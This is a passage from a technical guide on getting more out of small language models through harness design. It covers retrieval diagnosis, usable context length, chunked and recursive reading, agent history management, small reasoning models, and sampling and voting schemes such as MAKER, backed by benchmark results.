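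Small models also do much worse than large ones at recalling facts. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests what models can say about people, places and other entities, and counts failures to recognise the subject separately from errors of detail. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed to recognise the subject in 54.75% of answers, compared with 11.91% for large proprietary models. Errors of detail fell much less with size. The test included no models under 3 billion parameters, which would probably do worse.

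The harness can take over part of this job. It can search with the employee's own words before the model runs, add a glossary to the index, or fetch the rule for every expense category on the form without waiting for a request. These methods work best when the developer can predict what the model will need.

Procedures need no search, because a harness can put them in every prompt. For example, "Leave out the fees, add the rest, compare the sum with the limit" fits on one line. The model still has to carry out the steps in order, and in its output, a missing step looks much like a missing fact.

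### Supplying the fact by hand

To find out which one is missing, the developer can put the fact into the prompt by hand and run the case again. If the model now succeeds, it lacked the fact. If it still fails, better search won't help. Doing this in stages also shows where the retrieval system breaks down. Suppose the assistant, using its own search, fails 60 forms:

| What the developer adds | Forms that now pass | Probable fault |
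|---|---|---|
| The right paragraph from the manual | 25 | The search missed it |
| The rule alone, in one plain sentence | 15 more | The model misread the paragraph |
| Nothing further | 20 still fail | Reasoning, or the instructions |

The developer should supply the rule, such as "budgets above 2,000 euros need a director's signature", rather than the conclusion that this form needs a signature, because a test that includes the conclusion shows only that the model can copy.

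The 60 forms also need a second run with nothing added, because some of them failed by chance. If 8 pass on that rerun, about 8 of the 25 successes in the first row may be luck. Forms that passed before should also be run with the added text, because Pandey's results show that extra text can spoil a correct answer. Another check is to change the fact. If the sentence gives the limit as 3,000 euros and the model still requires a signature for a 2,300-euro trip, it is not using the text.

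The developer can test a case such as the hotel bill with two nights after the conference in the same way, by adding the sentence "The conference ended on 14 May". If the model then flags the extra nights, a lookup of conference dates would fix the problem. If it still approves the trip, it did not compare the date with the bill, and adding documents to the index will not fix that.

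## Handling inputs longer than the model can use

A search program keeps the prompt short by picking out a few passages, but some jobs need far more text. An employee may ask what a long audit concludes, or an agent may be 40 steps into a task and need results from the first ten. The text for these jobs can exceed the model's usable context even when it fits in the advertised window.

### Advertised and usable context

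Small models now advertise windows of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. Liquid AI tested several models on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks such as finding planted numbers and following chains of variables, with 128,000 tokens of input. It also ran AA-LCR, in which each question needs facts from several long documents:

| Model | Parameters | RULER at 128,000 tokens | AA-LCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7B | 65.6 | 52.8 |
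| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.5B | 38.0 | 49.3 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6B | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.7B | 84.6 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.7B | 87.1 | 62.0 |

LFM2.5-2.6B can do almost nothing with an input this long. Liquid AI ran these tests and makes two of these models, but the near-zero NoLiMa score that OpenBMB reports for LFM2.5-2.6B supports the finding. NoLiMa's questions share almost no words with the passages that answer them.

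Larger models can fail in the same way. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that Velvet-14B, which has an advertised window of 128,000 tokens, scored 85.5% on RULER at 4,000 tokens, 34.4% at 16,000 and zero at 32,000.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models on business documents generated from a database of invented facts, so that the right answers were known in advance. Some questions could be answered from one document, and others required counting or comparing across many. DeepSeek V3.1, a leading open model of 2025 with 671 billion parameters, gives a large-model figure to compare with the small ones:

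| Model | One document (32,000 tokens) | Across documents (32,000 tokens) | All questions (32,000 tokens) | All questions (128,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.0% | 5.9% | 24.8% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.8% | 18.1% | 42.7% | 31.0% |
| Granite 4.0 H Micro (3B) | 46.3% | 21.6% | 38.4% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3 4B (July 2025) | 88.2% | 75.6% | 79.4% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 97.2% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 90.5% |

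(The totals include questions about things that appear nowhere in the documents.)

Llama 3.2 3B invented answers to 42% of the questions about things missing from the input when the input was 32,000 tokens long, and to 57% at 128,000. The two Llama models date from 2024, and Qwen3 4B did far better at almost the same size, so these results are weak evidence about the best current small models. Developers should still ask for separate scores on questions that span documents, because Llama 3.2 3B answered half of the single-document questions correctly but fewer than a fifth of those that spanned documents.

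A developer can measure a model's usable context on the actual task by taking test cases that the model passes with short inputs and padding them with other real documents to 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The usable context is the longest input at which the pass rate stays above the required minimum. With a minimum of 80%, Velvet-14B's usable context on RULER would be between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens.

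### How much of the text a question needs

Model makers often support their claims about long context windows with "needle in a haystack" tests, in which the model has to find one planted sentence. Frontier models have largely solved these tests. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered such questions very accurately wherever the sentence was, even when the window was almost full. Chroma, a company that sells search databases, objects that the test mostly measures word matching and doesn't represent real work.

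Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, argue that a model's usable context can only be stated for a particular kind of task. They sort tasks by how the work grows with the length of the text:

- To find one sentence, the model needs the same small amount of evidence however long the text is.
- To count or classify entries, it needs nearly every line, so the work doubles when the text doubles. OOLONG, a benchmark of this kind, asks about the categories of thousands of short entries.
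- To compare entries with each other, it needs nearly every pair, so the work quadruples when the text doubles. The authors built OOLONG-Pairs to test this.

GPT-5, a frontier model of 2025, scored 44 out of 100 on OOLONG with 131,000 tokens and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs with 32,000. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that newer frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on the easier versions of its 128,000-token tasks, but their scores collapsed on the harder ones.

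### Why accuracy falls with length

Irrelevant text is the best-established cause of poor performance on long inputs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, by inserting unrelated essays between the evidence and the question. Even when the models retrieved all the evidence correctly, they often failed problems that they could solve when the input was short.

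Removing text from a long input can improve a model's answers. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from a full text and then from only the three best-matching passages. Their scores were 10 to 19 points higher with the shorter input. Part of that gain came from formatting, because two of the models sometimes produced unreadable output when they had the full text. When only readable answers are counted, Gemma 3 12B's gain is 9 points instead of 19.

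Training on short texts is a likely cause of small models' trouble with long inputs. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training on 10 trillion tokens with a context of 4,096 tokens, followed by 1 trillion with a context of 32,768. For LFM3, Liquid AI extended the window to 256,000 tokens during the last 3.5 trillion of 22 trillion training tokens. LFM3-1.7B handles long inputs much better than LFM2.5-2.6B, but the company also changed the architecture, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from training.

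Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, offer a broader hypothesis, that a long history is unlike anything in the model's training. As evidence, they trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short versions of six tasks, and it improved much less on longer versions than on the short ones.

Limited attention is a more speculative explanation. Attention lets each token draw on earlier ones. A layer gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one, so any weight on the rest of the input leaves less for a relevant sentence. Small models also restrict attention to save computation. In LFM3-1.7B, only 6 of the 24 layers can draw on the whole input. Another 5 use the last 256 tokens, and the other 13 combine only a few neighbouring tokens.

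The evidence against these shortcuts is mixed. LFM3-1.7B uses them and still beats several larger models. Google DeepMind uses a similar mixture of local and global layers throughout its Gemma 4 family, but scores on MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can pick out one of eight near-identical passages, range from 19.1% for E2B to 66.4% for the 31-billion-parameter model. Size seems to matter more than the shortcuts within that family, but it is a poor guide across families. *Accuracy Is Speed* (2026) found that Phi3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, beat models in the 8-billion class at several lengths, particularly from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens.

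A developer who can change the weights might train the model further on long documents. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) compares ways of choosing such documents for Qwen2.5-3B. If the weights are fixed, the developer has to shorten the input to each call.

### Reading in pieces

Suppose an employee wants to ask a question about a 60,000-token (about 45,000-word) audit of the company's travel spending. The harness cuts the audit into 30 pieces of 2,000 tokens and calls the model once for each piece, including the question and a short instruction each time. If the question and instruction take 200 tokens and the answer up to 400, each call uses at most 2,600 tokens, which fits within the roughly 4,000 that are realistic on a phone. Ordinary code then drops the "not found" replies and returns the rest.

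Each piece can repeat the last 200 tokens of the one before, so that a cut is less likely to separate a figure from its heading. This raises the number of calls to 34.

A question such as "What did a hotel night in Vienna cost on average?" can still be answered when the input is split into 30 pieces and the model is asked about each one, because the answer is in a single piece. But the model may invent answers for the other 29. If it does so for 5% of the pieces that contain no answer, the chance of at least one false answer is about 77%. The harness can ask for the exact sentence that supports each answer and check that it occurs in the piece. This catches invented sentences, but not real sentences that fail to support the answer, such as one about hotel prices in Venice.

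Answering "How many trips went over the hotel limit?" requires reading every piece. The model can count within each piece, and code can add the counts. If each count is right 95% of the time, all 30 will be right only 21% of the time, so this works for a rough total but not for an exact one.

Processing the audit in pieces fails for a question like "Does the finance director's remark in the foreword contradict the recommendation in the last chapter?" No call includes both passages, and when the model processes the foreword, it can't tell which remark will matter. Checking every pair of pieces would take 435 calls. Each would exceed 4,000 tokens, which is too long for the phone, and together they would be about 29 times the length of the audit. Having the model list everything the director says about hotels in each piece would work, but only if the employee already knows that hotels are the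 topic.

Similar errors appear in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), which trained a 35-billion-parameter mixture of experts to split documents, process the parts and merge the results. On OOLONG's counting tasks, mistakes in labelling the parts and merging the results accumulated as documents grew.

The harness can also have the model read only the most promising pieces of a long text. *Periscope* (2026) uses Qwen3.5-4B itself, with its weights unchanged, to identify the pieces that matter for the question. The model answered 40.3% of questions correctly from these pieces, 36.2% from pieces chosen by a dense search and 33.6% from random pieces. The gains over random choice are modest. Pieces of 500 tokens worked better than pieces of 1,000.

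A structured guide to a code base can help a very small model answer questions about the code. In *FastCode* (2026), Ministral-3b, with 3 billion parameters, scored 36.13 with such a guide, and Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 35.77 without one. The result shows how much the right context can help, but giving the guide only to the smaller model favours it in the comparison.

### Keeping notes while reading

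A sequence of calls can carry notes forward to connect distant passages, which separate calls can't do. For the audit, the first call would read piece 1 and write up to 400 tokens of notes. Each later call would receive the question, the notes so far and the next piece, and would write new notes to replace the old ones. The model would then answer from the final notes alone. The input to each call doesn't grow with the length of the document.

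The foreword remark can now reach the last chapter, but only if all 29 rewrites keep it. If each rewrite keeps it 98% of the time, it lasts through the whole audit 56% of the time. *Realize What Matters* (2026) criticises MemAgent, the best-known system of this kind, for reading the text only once, which leaves it no way to reread an early passage that later turns out to matter.

*MemAgent* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the model to keep good notes, with a program rewarding it for correct final answers. According to *SkyRL-Agent* (2025), a MemAgent model with 7 billion parameters reached 79.69% on questions hidden among unrelated paragraphs. *InfoMem* (2026) points out a weakness of this training. A right answer earns the same reward whether the notes were good or poor. *MemReread* (2026) trains models to go back and read again when a question needs it. All of these methods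 change the model's weights.

*PI-Mem* (2026) also offers a version that needs no training. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, read the text in pieces of 15,000 tokens and kept notes of 4,000 tokens. It answered 78% of questions correctly with 7,000 tokens of text and 67% with 3.6 million, a small drop for a 500-fold increase in length. Every score is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that each length was tested on only 64 questions and that each score is uncertain by about 11 points either way. Changing the piece size from 5,000 to 25,000 tokens made no consistent difference.

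A developer can try much of this with a prompt, such as the one for Qwen3 models in *The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026). With that prompt, the model loads texts of up to 8,000 tokens whole. For longer texts, it chooses between reading every piece in order and searching by keyword. It takes notes as it goes and deletes each piece from its context after reading it. The limits would need to be lower on a phone.

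MemAgent, SkyRL-Agent and PI-Mem all used models with at least 7 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a model with 2 billion would do. Writing good notes requires the model to judge what will matter later, and a small model may do this badly even when it can answer a direct question about each piece of the input.

### Searching the document with code

Zhang and colleagues' recursive language models store the long text as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it all in the prompt. The prompt includes only the text's length, its opening and instructions for reaching the rest. The model then writes code to work with the text. For the Vienna question, a few lines could search the audit for "Vienna" and print the surrounding sentences. To count trips, the code could split the audit into sections, call the model on each one, and add up the results. After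 each run, the session returns only a shortened printout, and the model writes more code until it stores a final answer.

Unlike splitting the text into fixed pieces, this lets the model choose the method for each question, and the loop can launch more calls than the model could write out one by one. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 scored 58.0 when it worked this way, up from 0.1. An agent that summarised the text whenever its window filled up still scored 0.1, because a summary drops details before it's clear which pairs will matter.

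The gains on OOLONG depend heavily on the model. The table combines results from Zhang and colleagues with those in *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce them:

| Model | Parameters | Reading directly | Recursive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | not published | 44.0 | 56.0 |
| Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion | 86.6 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 670 billion | 0.0 | 42.1 |
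| Qwen3-Coder | 480 billion | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.0 | 24.0 |

Recursive reading made Kimi K2 worse, and it can also hurt performance on simple tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 found every planted sentence when it read the text directly, 85% of them when it could call itself on parts of the text, and 70% when those calls could make further calls. A harness should therefore use recursive reading only for inputs that the model can't handle directly.

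Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0 to 24, less than half of GPT-5's. Zhang and colleagues found that models without enough coding ability struggle in this role, and even Qwen3-Coder often wrote code with syntax errors. Some models also make far too many calls. Qwen3-Coder made thousands for basic tasks, which would be unusable on a phone, until the researchers added a warning to its prompt.

Retraining can improve a model's performance on long inputs. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 worked examples from the 480-billion-parameter model, and its scores in the recursive harness rose by a median of 28%. In their later paper, they trained a 30-billion-parameter model in this harness on short tasks, and much of what it learned carried over to versions 2 to 64 times longer. They also trained a 27-billion-parameter model on synthetic exercises, which improved its scores on hard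 long-text tasks by 26.9% on average and halved the tokens it used.

When the model is small and its weights are fixed, a developer can write the program instead. Zhang and colleagues observe that the calls on individual pieces are ordinary questions, and that the hard part is deciding how to divide the work. If employees mostly ask for figures, totals and lists, the developer can write one tested loop for each type and leave only the reading to the model. This doesn't handle questions that fit none of the loops. For those, a large cloud model could plan the reading while the small model does it on the device, so that the document stays there.

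### Long agent histories

An agent's input grows with every tool result. Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, measured what this does to frontier and large open models. They built 15 office-style tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. The instructions stayed the same while the authors added more courses, emails or products, until the agent needed to read anywhere from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each model attempted 75 tasks at each length:

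| Model | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 74.7% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

The weaker models kept up with the stronger ones while the history was short, but fell behind once it reached about 32,000 tokens. Zeng and colleagues did not test small models, which would probably fall behind at shorter lengths.

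The agents failed in several ways that were rare with short histories. They failed to follow formatting instructions, and one copied a machine reading of 1.61 as 2.46. Another agent, searching a shop's catalogue of more than 200 products, fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped. A program could have prevented this failure by fetching every page before the model saw any results.

Zeng and colleagues also tested ways of managing the history at 128,000 tokens. Summarising it when it passed a threshold raised the scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash by less than 3 points and lowered GPT-5.2's by about as much. Letting the model write code that calls the tools and returns only the final result helped much more, raising GPT-5.2 from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek V3.2 from 10.7% to 24.0%.

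Methods that the model has to manage itself were riskier. A tool for saving and rereading notes raised GPT-5.2's score to 44.0% but lowered DeepSeek V3.2's to 8.0%. For a small model, letting the harness select what to keep is probably safer.

A ready-made harness can also lower a model's score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 34.0% with a plain loop of tool calls and 26.7% in Anthropic's own Claude Agent harness. The difference is five or six tasks out of 75, which could be chance. But in the recorded runs, the model launched many helper agents without the tools they needed, filled its context with their useless replies, and sometimes invented the missing details, which may explain the drop. The same model reached 49.3% with Anthropic's version of code-based tool calling, so the problem was the particular combination of features.

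Later work on the same benchmark shows that success depends heavily on how the harness shortens the history. *TRACER* (2026) found that cutting every old tool result in half made the agent fail almost every task, while keeping everything gave 37% success on the longest settings. It trained a policy to decide how much of each result to keep, which did better than keeping everything. *Beyond Memory* (2026) instead keeps a short record of the task's current state and what remains to be done, and updates it after each tool result. Success stayed roughly level from 96,000 to 256,000 tokens, and at 256,000 it was 11 to 16 points above the best alternative.

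The travel-form assistant can avoid most of this. If an employee asks it to process 20 forms at 1,500 tokens each, the history would reach 30,000 tokens. But no form depends on another, so the harness can start each one with an empty context and store the decisions in a table. If the employee then asks which department had the most rejected forms, code can count the rows without sending the forms back to the model.

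## Getting through long chains of reasoning

A small model can have the right facts and a short input and still fail because the problem takes too many steps. In the example of the 60 failed forms, 20 still failed after the developer put the rule into the prompt in one plain sentence, and weak reasoning was a probable cause. More documents won't fix such cases, but more computation might, and a harness can supply it without changing the weights.

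### Why long problems have to be written out

A language model does the same amount of computation for every token, whether the token is part of a greeting or the answer to a hard sum. The computation runs through a fixed number of layers, 24 in LFM3-1.7B, and each layer can build only on the results of earlier ones. This limits how many dependent steps the model can do for one token. If it must begin its reply with the total of a 12-line expense claim, it has to do all the additions within those layers. If it writes a running total after every line, it goes through all the layers at least once per addition and can use the totals it has already written.

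Any written step can go wrong, though, and large models also fail on long chains. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) report in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that the leading models of 2025 usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and almost never with many more. Planning was not the problem, since putting the strategy in the prompt hardly helps and the same models can write a program that solves the puzzle, as Pushkin and Abbé (2026) point out in *LEAD*.

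### What the best small reasoning models reach

Reasoning depth depends much less on size than factual recall does. The clearest evidence comes from Sina Weibo, the Chinese social media company, which took two small open models and trained them further on mathematics and code. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, describe VibeThinker-1.5B, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, describe its successor, which is at the upper edge of the small range. AIME and HMMT are American mathematics competitions for strong school students, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems with automatic tests:

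| Model | Parameters | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (before Weibo's training) | 1.5B | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 36.8 | 23.6 | 26.9 | 40.1 |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 36.7 | 26.0 | 29.1 | 41.7 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5B | 74.4 | 50.4 | 51.1 | 46.7 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 91.4 | 89.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.7B | 79.8 | 73.8 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
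| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 93.1 | 90.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not published | 96.0 | 97.5 | 87.4 | 91.9 |

(Many of the scores for other companies' models come from those companies, and LiveCodeBench v6 exists in an easier and a harder version, so small differences mean little.)

VibeThinker-3B comes close to DeepSeek V3.2, a model more than 200 times its size, on the two mathematics tests and on code. It is further behind Gemini 3 Pro, a frontier model of late 2025. Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM3 score about 37 on AIME, about 40% of VibeThinker-3B's score, so a developer who needs long reasoning should choose the model carefully before building around it.

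Weibo's method has two main stages. The model first learns from worked solutions that larger models wrote. It then solves problems itself, and a program checks the final answer or runs the code and rewards correct attempts. Training VibeThinker-1.5B this way cost about $7,800 in computing, not counting the cost of the original model.

Published test questions can leak into training data and inflate a score. The 1.5B model's starting point dates from September 2024, before AIME 2025, and Weibo removed training examples that overlapped with the tests. Xu and colleagues also tested the 3B model on 32 new problems from LeetCode programming contests held in April and May 2026, with four attempts at each. VibeThinker-3B passed 123 of 128 attempts, compared with 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to explain the model's skill. But few programmers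 would replace Claude Opus 4.6 with VibeThinker-3B, so the contest probably measures the narrow skill of solving short, self-contained puzzles in one go.

### What narrow training leaves out

On GPQA Diamond, which needs scientific knowledge as well as reasoning, VibeThinker-3B scores about 22 points below Gemini 3 Pro, and also below the more general Qwen3.5-4B. To explain this, Xu and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning consists of reusable procedures, such as searching, checking constraints and correcting errors, that can be compressed into few parameters, while separate facts can't. Li's measurements support the part about facts. The evidence for the part about reasoning is weak because it comes from two models from one company, both trained mainly on problems with checkable answers.

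The model also lacks skills an assistant needs. The model card in TerraBytes' *VibeThinker-3B* recommends against using it for function calling or as an autonomous coding agent, because it was not trained on data for those tasks. In WeiboAI's *Thought process Bug In LM-Studio*, the developers confirm that the model doesn't officially support tool calls and always writes a chain of thought before it answers. In the travel example, it could not fetch form 217, so a program or another small model would have to collect the form and the policy and give it a self-contained problem.

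VibeThinker-3B's reasoning chains are long. In the last part of its supervised training, it learned only from worked solutions of at least 5,000 tokens, more than the roughly 4,000 that are realistic on a phone. The scores in the table come from runs with no added length limit, so a phone that cuts the chain off at 4,000 tokens would not reproduce them.

### Sampling many answers and scoring them

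Because a model picks tokens partly at random, a harness can run it many times on the same problem and get different answers. If the model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, at least one of 16 independent attempts will be right 81% of the time. The harness then has to find the right answer, which is easy for code because a program can run the tests. For other problems, the harness can take the most common answer, which works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.

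A scorer, usually a separate language model trained to rate solutions, can do better. Many scorers rate one step at a time, and these are called process reward models. In best-of-N sampling, the small model writes N complete solutions and the harness keeps the one with the highest score. Beam search uses the scorer while the solutions are being written. With N = 16, the model writes 16 versions of the first step, the scorer picks the best four, the model continues each of these in four ways, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did best with best-of-N on easy problems and with beam search on harder ones.

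Selecting among sampled answers works only if at least one of them is correct. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that extra sampling let a small model beat one 14 times larger, but only on problems the small model already solved some of the time.

Scorers also make mistakes, which can lead a beam search to a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues give an example where the task is to find the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. With one scorer, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 660, which contains a 6, and the scorer gave that final line 0.81 out of 1. With a different scorer, the same model found the correct answer, 2220. Some scorers gave low marks to correct steps, missed obvious errors or favoured short solutions. On one 8-billion-parameter model, beam search with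 the weaker scorers did worse than a plain majority vote.

### The claim that a 1B model can beat a 405B model

Liu and colleagues reported that Llama-3.2-1B could outscore Llama-3.1-405B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In Hugging Face's earlier *Scaling test-time compute*, Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters outscored larger ones with 8 and 70 billion. These results are real but depend on several conditions.

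The 1B model beat the 405B model on only one of the two tests, and by a small margin. With a budget of N = 512, it scored 72.2% on MATH-500 against the 405B model's 71.4%, a difference of four problems. On the harder AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, it solved three and the 405B model solved seven. A 3B model with the same kind of search beat the 405B model on both tests, scoring 75.6% on MATH-500 and solving nine AIME problems.

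The two sides also worked under different rules. The 405B model wrote one answer per problem, while the 1B model had a search and a scorer. Large models gain from this treatment too, though less:

| MATH-500 score | One answer | Majority vote | Search with scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0 | 39.0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.4 | 68.4 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

Qwen2.5-1.5B with search beats Qwen2.5-72B answering once. When both use search, the larger model leads by 6 points, down from 29 without search.

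The "1B" also leaves out part of the system. The scorers in the study had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, all larger than the 1B model, and Liu and colleagues don't name the one behind the headline result. They report that a 7-billion-parameter model reached 88.0% with a 7B scorer and 91.0% with a 72B scorer. The 1B model also often failed to mark its final answer in the required format, so a 32-billion-parameter model extracted the answers. A phone would have to hold the scorer as well as the small model, and a developer quoting the result should add up the parameters of every model that ran.

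All of these tests used mathematics, and training mattered more than search. VibeThinker-1.5B later scored 80.3% on AIME 2024 with one answer per problem and no scorer. Its successor, VibeThinker-3B, can also work without a separate scorer. It writes 32 solutions, lists five key claims from each and judges those claims itself. Each claim it rejects sharply reduces the weight of that solution's answer. This method raised its AIME 2026 score from 94.3 to 97.1, but its GPQA score reached only 72.9, up from 70.2, which again suggests that repeated attempts can't supply missing knowledge.

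### One step per call, with a vote on each

Sampling whole solutions wastes good work, because one wrong line spoils an otherwise correct attempt. Meyerson and colleagues built MAKER, a system that splits the task into single steps and corrects errors at each one. They tested it on Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

Each call to the model covers one move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The prompt contains only the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, and both go into the next prompt. Because no call includes the full history, the input stays short however long the task gets.

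The harness then repeats the same call, counts identical replies as votes, and accepts the first reply to lead every other by k votes. With k = 3, it stops after three replies if they all match, and otherwise continues until one leads by three.

Before counting a vote, the harness discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and requests a new one. Wrongly formatted replies include positions in which a disk is missing or appears twice. In tests, the error rate was about 1 in 1,000 for short replies and about 1 in 10 for those above roughly 700 tokens, where the model had often started repeating its arguments. Long replies were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The main benefit was fewer steps with two wrong votes in a row.

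With gpt-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model of unpublished size, and k = 3, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error, using at least 3.1 million calls. Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini because it had by far the lowest projected cost for the whole job among the proprietary models, although OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors per step. They also considered open models, including Llama-3.2-3B, and judged GPT-OSS-20B the best of these. The run shows that the method works with a cheap model, but it doesn't show that the method works with one under 3 billion parameters.

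### Ten steps worked out

Suppose an expense claim has ten receipts, and for each one the model must decide whether it counts towards the 2,000-euro limit. All ten decisions have to be right. If p is the chance that one reply is right, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the chance that the vote picks the right answer is:

per-step success after voting = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The formula comes from comparing any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead to the same sequence with every vote reversed, which ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the reversed one. The odds that voting picks the right answer are therefore the odds that a single reply is right, raised to the power k. A model that is right nine times in ten has odds of 9 to 1, and with k = 3 the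 odds become 9³, or 729 to 1.

The average number of votes per step is k(2P − 1)/(2p − 1), where P is the success rate after voting. For ten steps with k = 3, this gives:

| Success of one reply | Ten steps, one call each | One step after voting | Ten steps after voting | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 31 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 99.9% | 99% | 37 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 77% | 7% | 81 |
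| 0.4 | 0.01% | 23% | almost 0 | 81 |

At a per-step accuracy of 0.9, voting turns a system that usually fails into one that almost always succeeds, with fewer than four times as many calls. At 0.6, the system still fails 13 times out of 14, even with eight times as many calls. Raising k to 13 would let it complete all ten steps 95% of the time, but would take about 640 calls. At 0.4, voting makes things worse, because the wrong answer is more common than the right one and a vote is more likely to select it than a single reply is.

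The low result at 0.4 assumes that all the wrong replies agree, as they must in a yes-or-no decision. If the wrong replies are spread over several answers, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. For example, if a model choosing among seven spending categories picks the right one 40% of the time and each of the other six 10% of the time, voting with k = 3 selects the right category at least 90% of the time.

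Voting would also help with the audit in which the model counts trips in 30 separate pieces and gets each count right 95% of the time. With k = 3 and independent errors, the chance that all 30 counts are right rises from 21% to 99.6%, using about 100 calls.

### How the cost grows

Longer tasks need more reliable steps, so k, the number of votes by which an answer must lead to be accepted, has to rise, but only slowly. With a model that is right 90% of the time, a 95% chance of finishing ten steps correctly requires k = 3, and a million steps require k = 8. Meyerson and colleagues show that k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of calls grows only a little faster than the number of steps.

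The success rate of a single reply matters more. For a million steps, k must be 3 if the model is right 99.9% of the time, 4 at 99%, 8 at 90% and 42 at 60%. Below 50%, no k is large enough unless the wrong replies differ from one another. Discarded replies must also be paid for, so if the harness discards one in five, the bill rises by a quarter.

Giving the model several steps per call makes the job more expensive, because two replies count as the same vote only if they agree on every step, and long replies rarely do. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost grows by a factor of 1/p for every extra step in a call, where p is the chance of getting a step right. At 99% per step, bundling 100 steps multiplies the cost by about 2.7, and bundling 1,000 steps multiplies it by about 23,000. The formula leaves out the cost of repeating the instructions in every call, so for very short steps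 a bundle of two or three may still be cheaper.

Votes also have to be comparable. MAKER counts only exact matches, which works for answers such as a puzzle move, a category or a number. Two correct summaries of the same paragraph almost never match word for word, so the developer would need another model to decide which replies mean the same thing, and that model can be wrong too.

### When the same step fails every time

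The formula treats every vote as an independent draw with the same chance of being right. For gpt-4.1-mini on Towers of Hanoi, this was nearly true. In two runs over the same 10,000 random steps, the model got no step wrong both times. Even so, one of the million steps took 18 votes. In the wrong replies, the model misjudged which disk was on top of a peg and tried to put disk 13 on disk 2.

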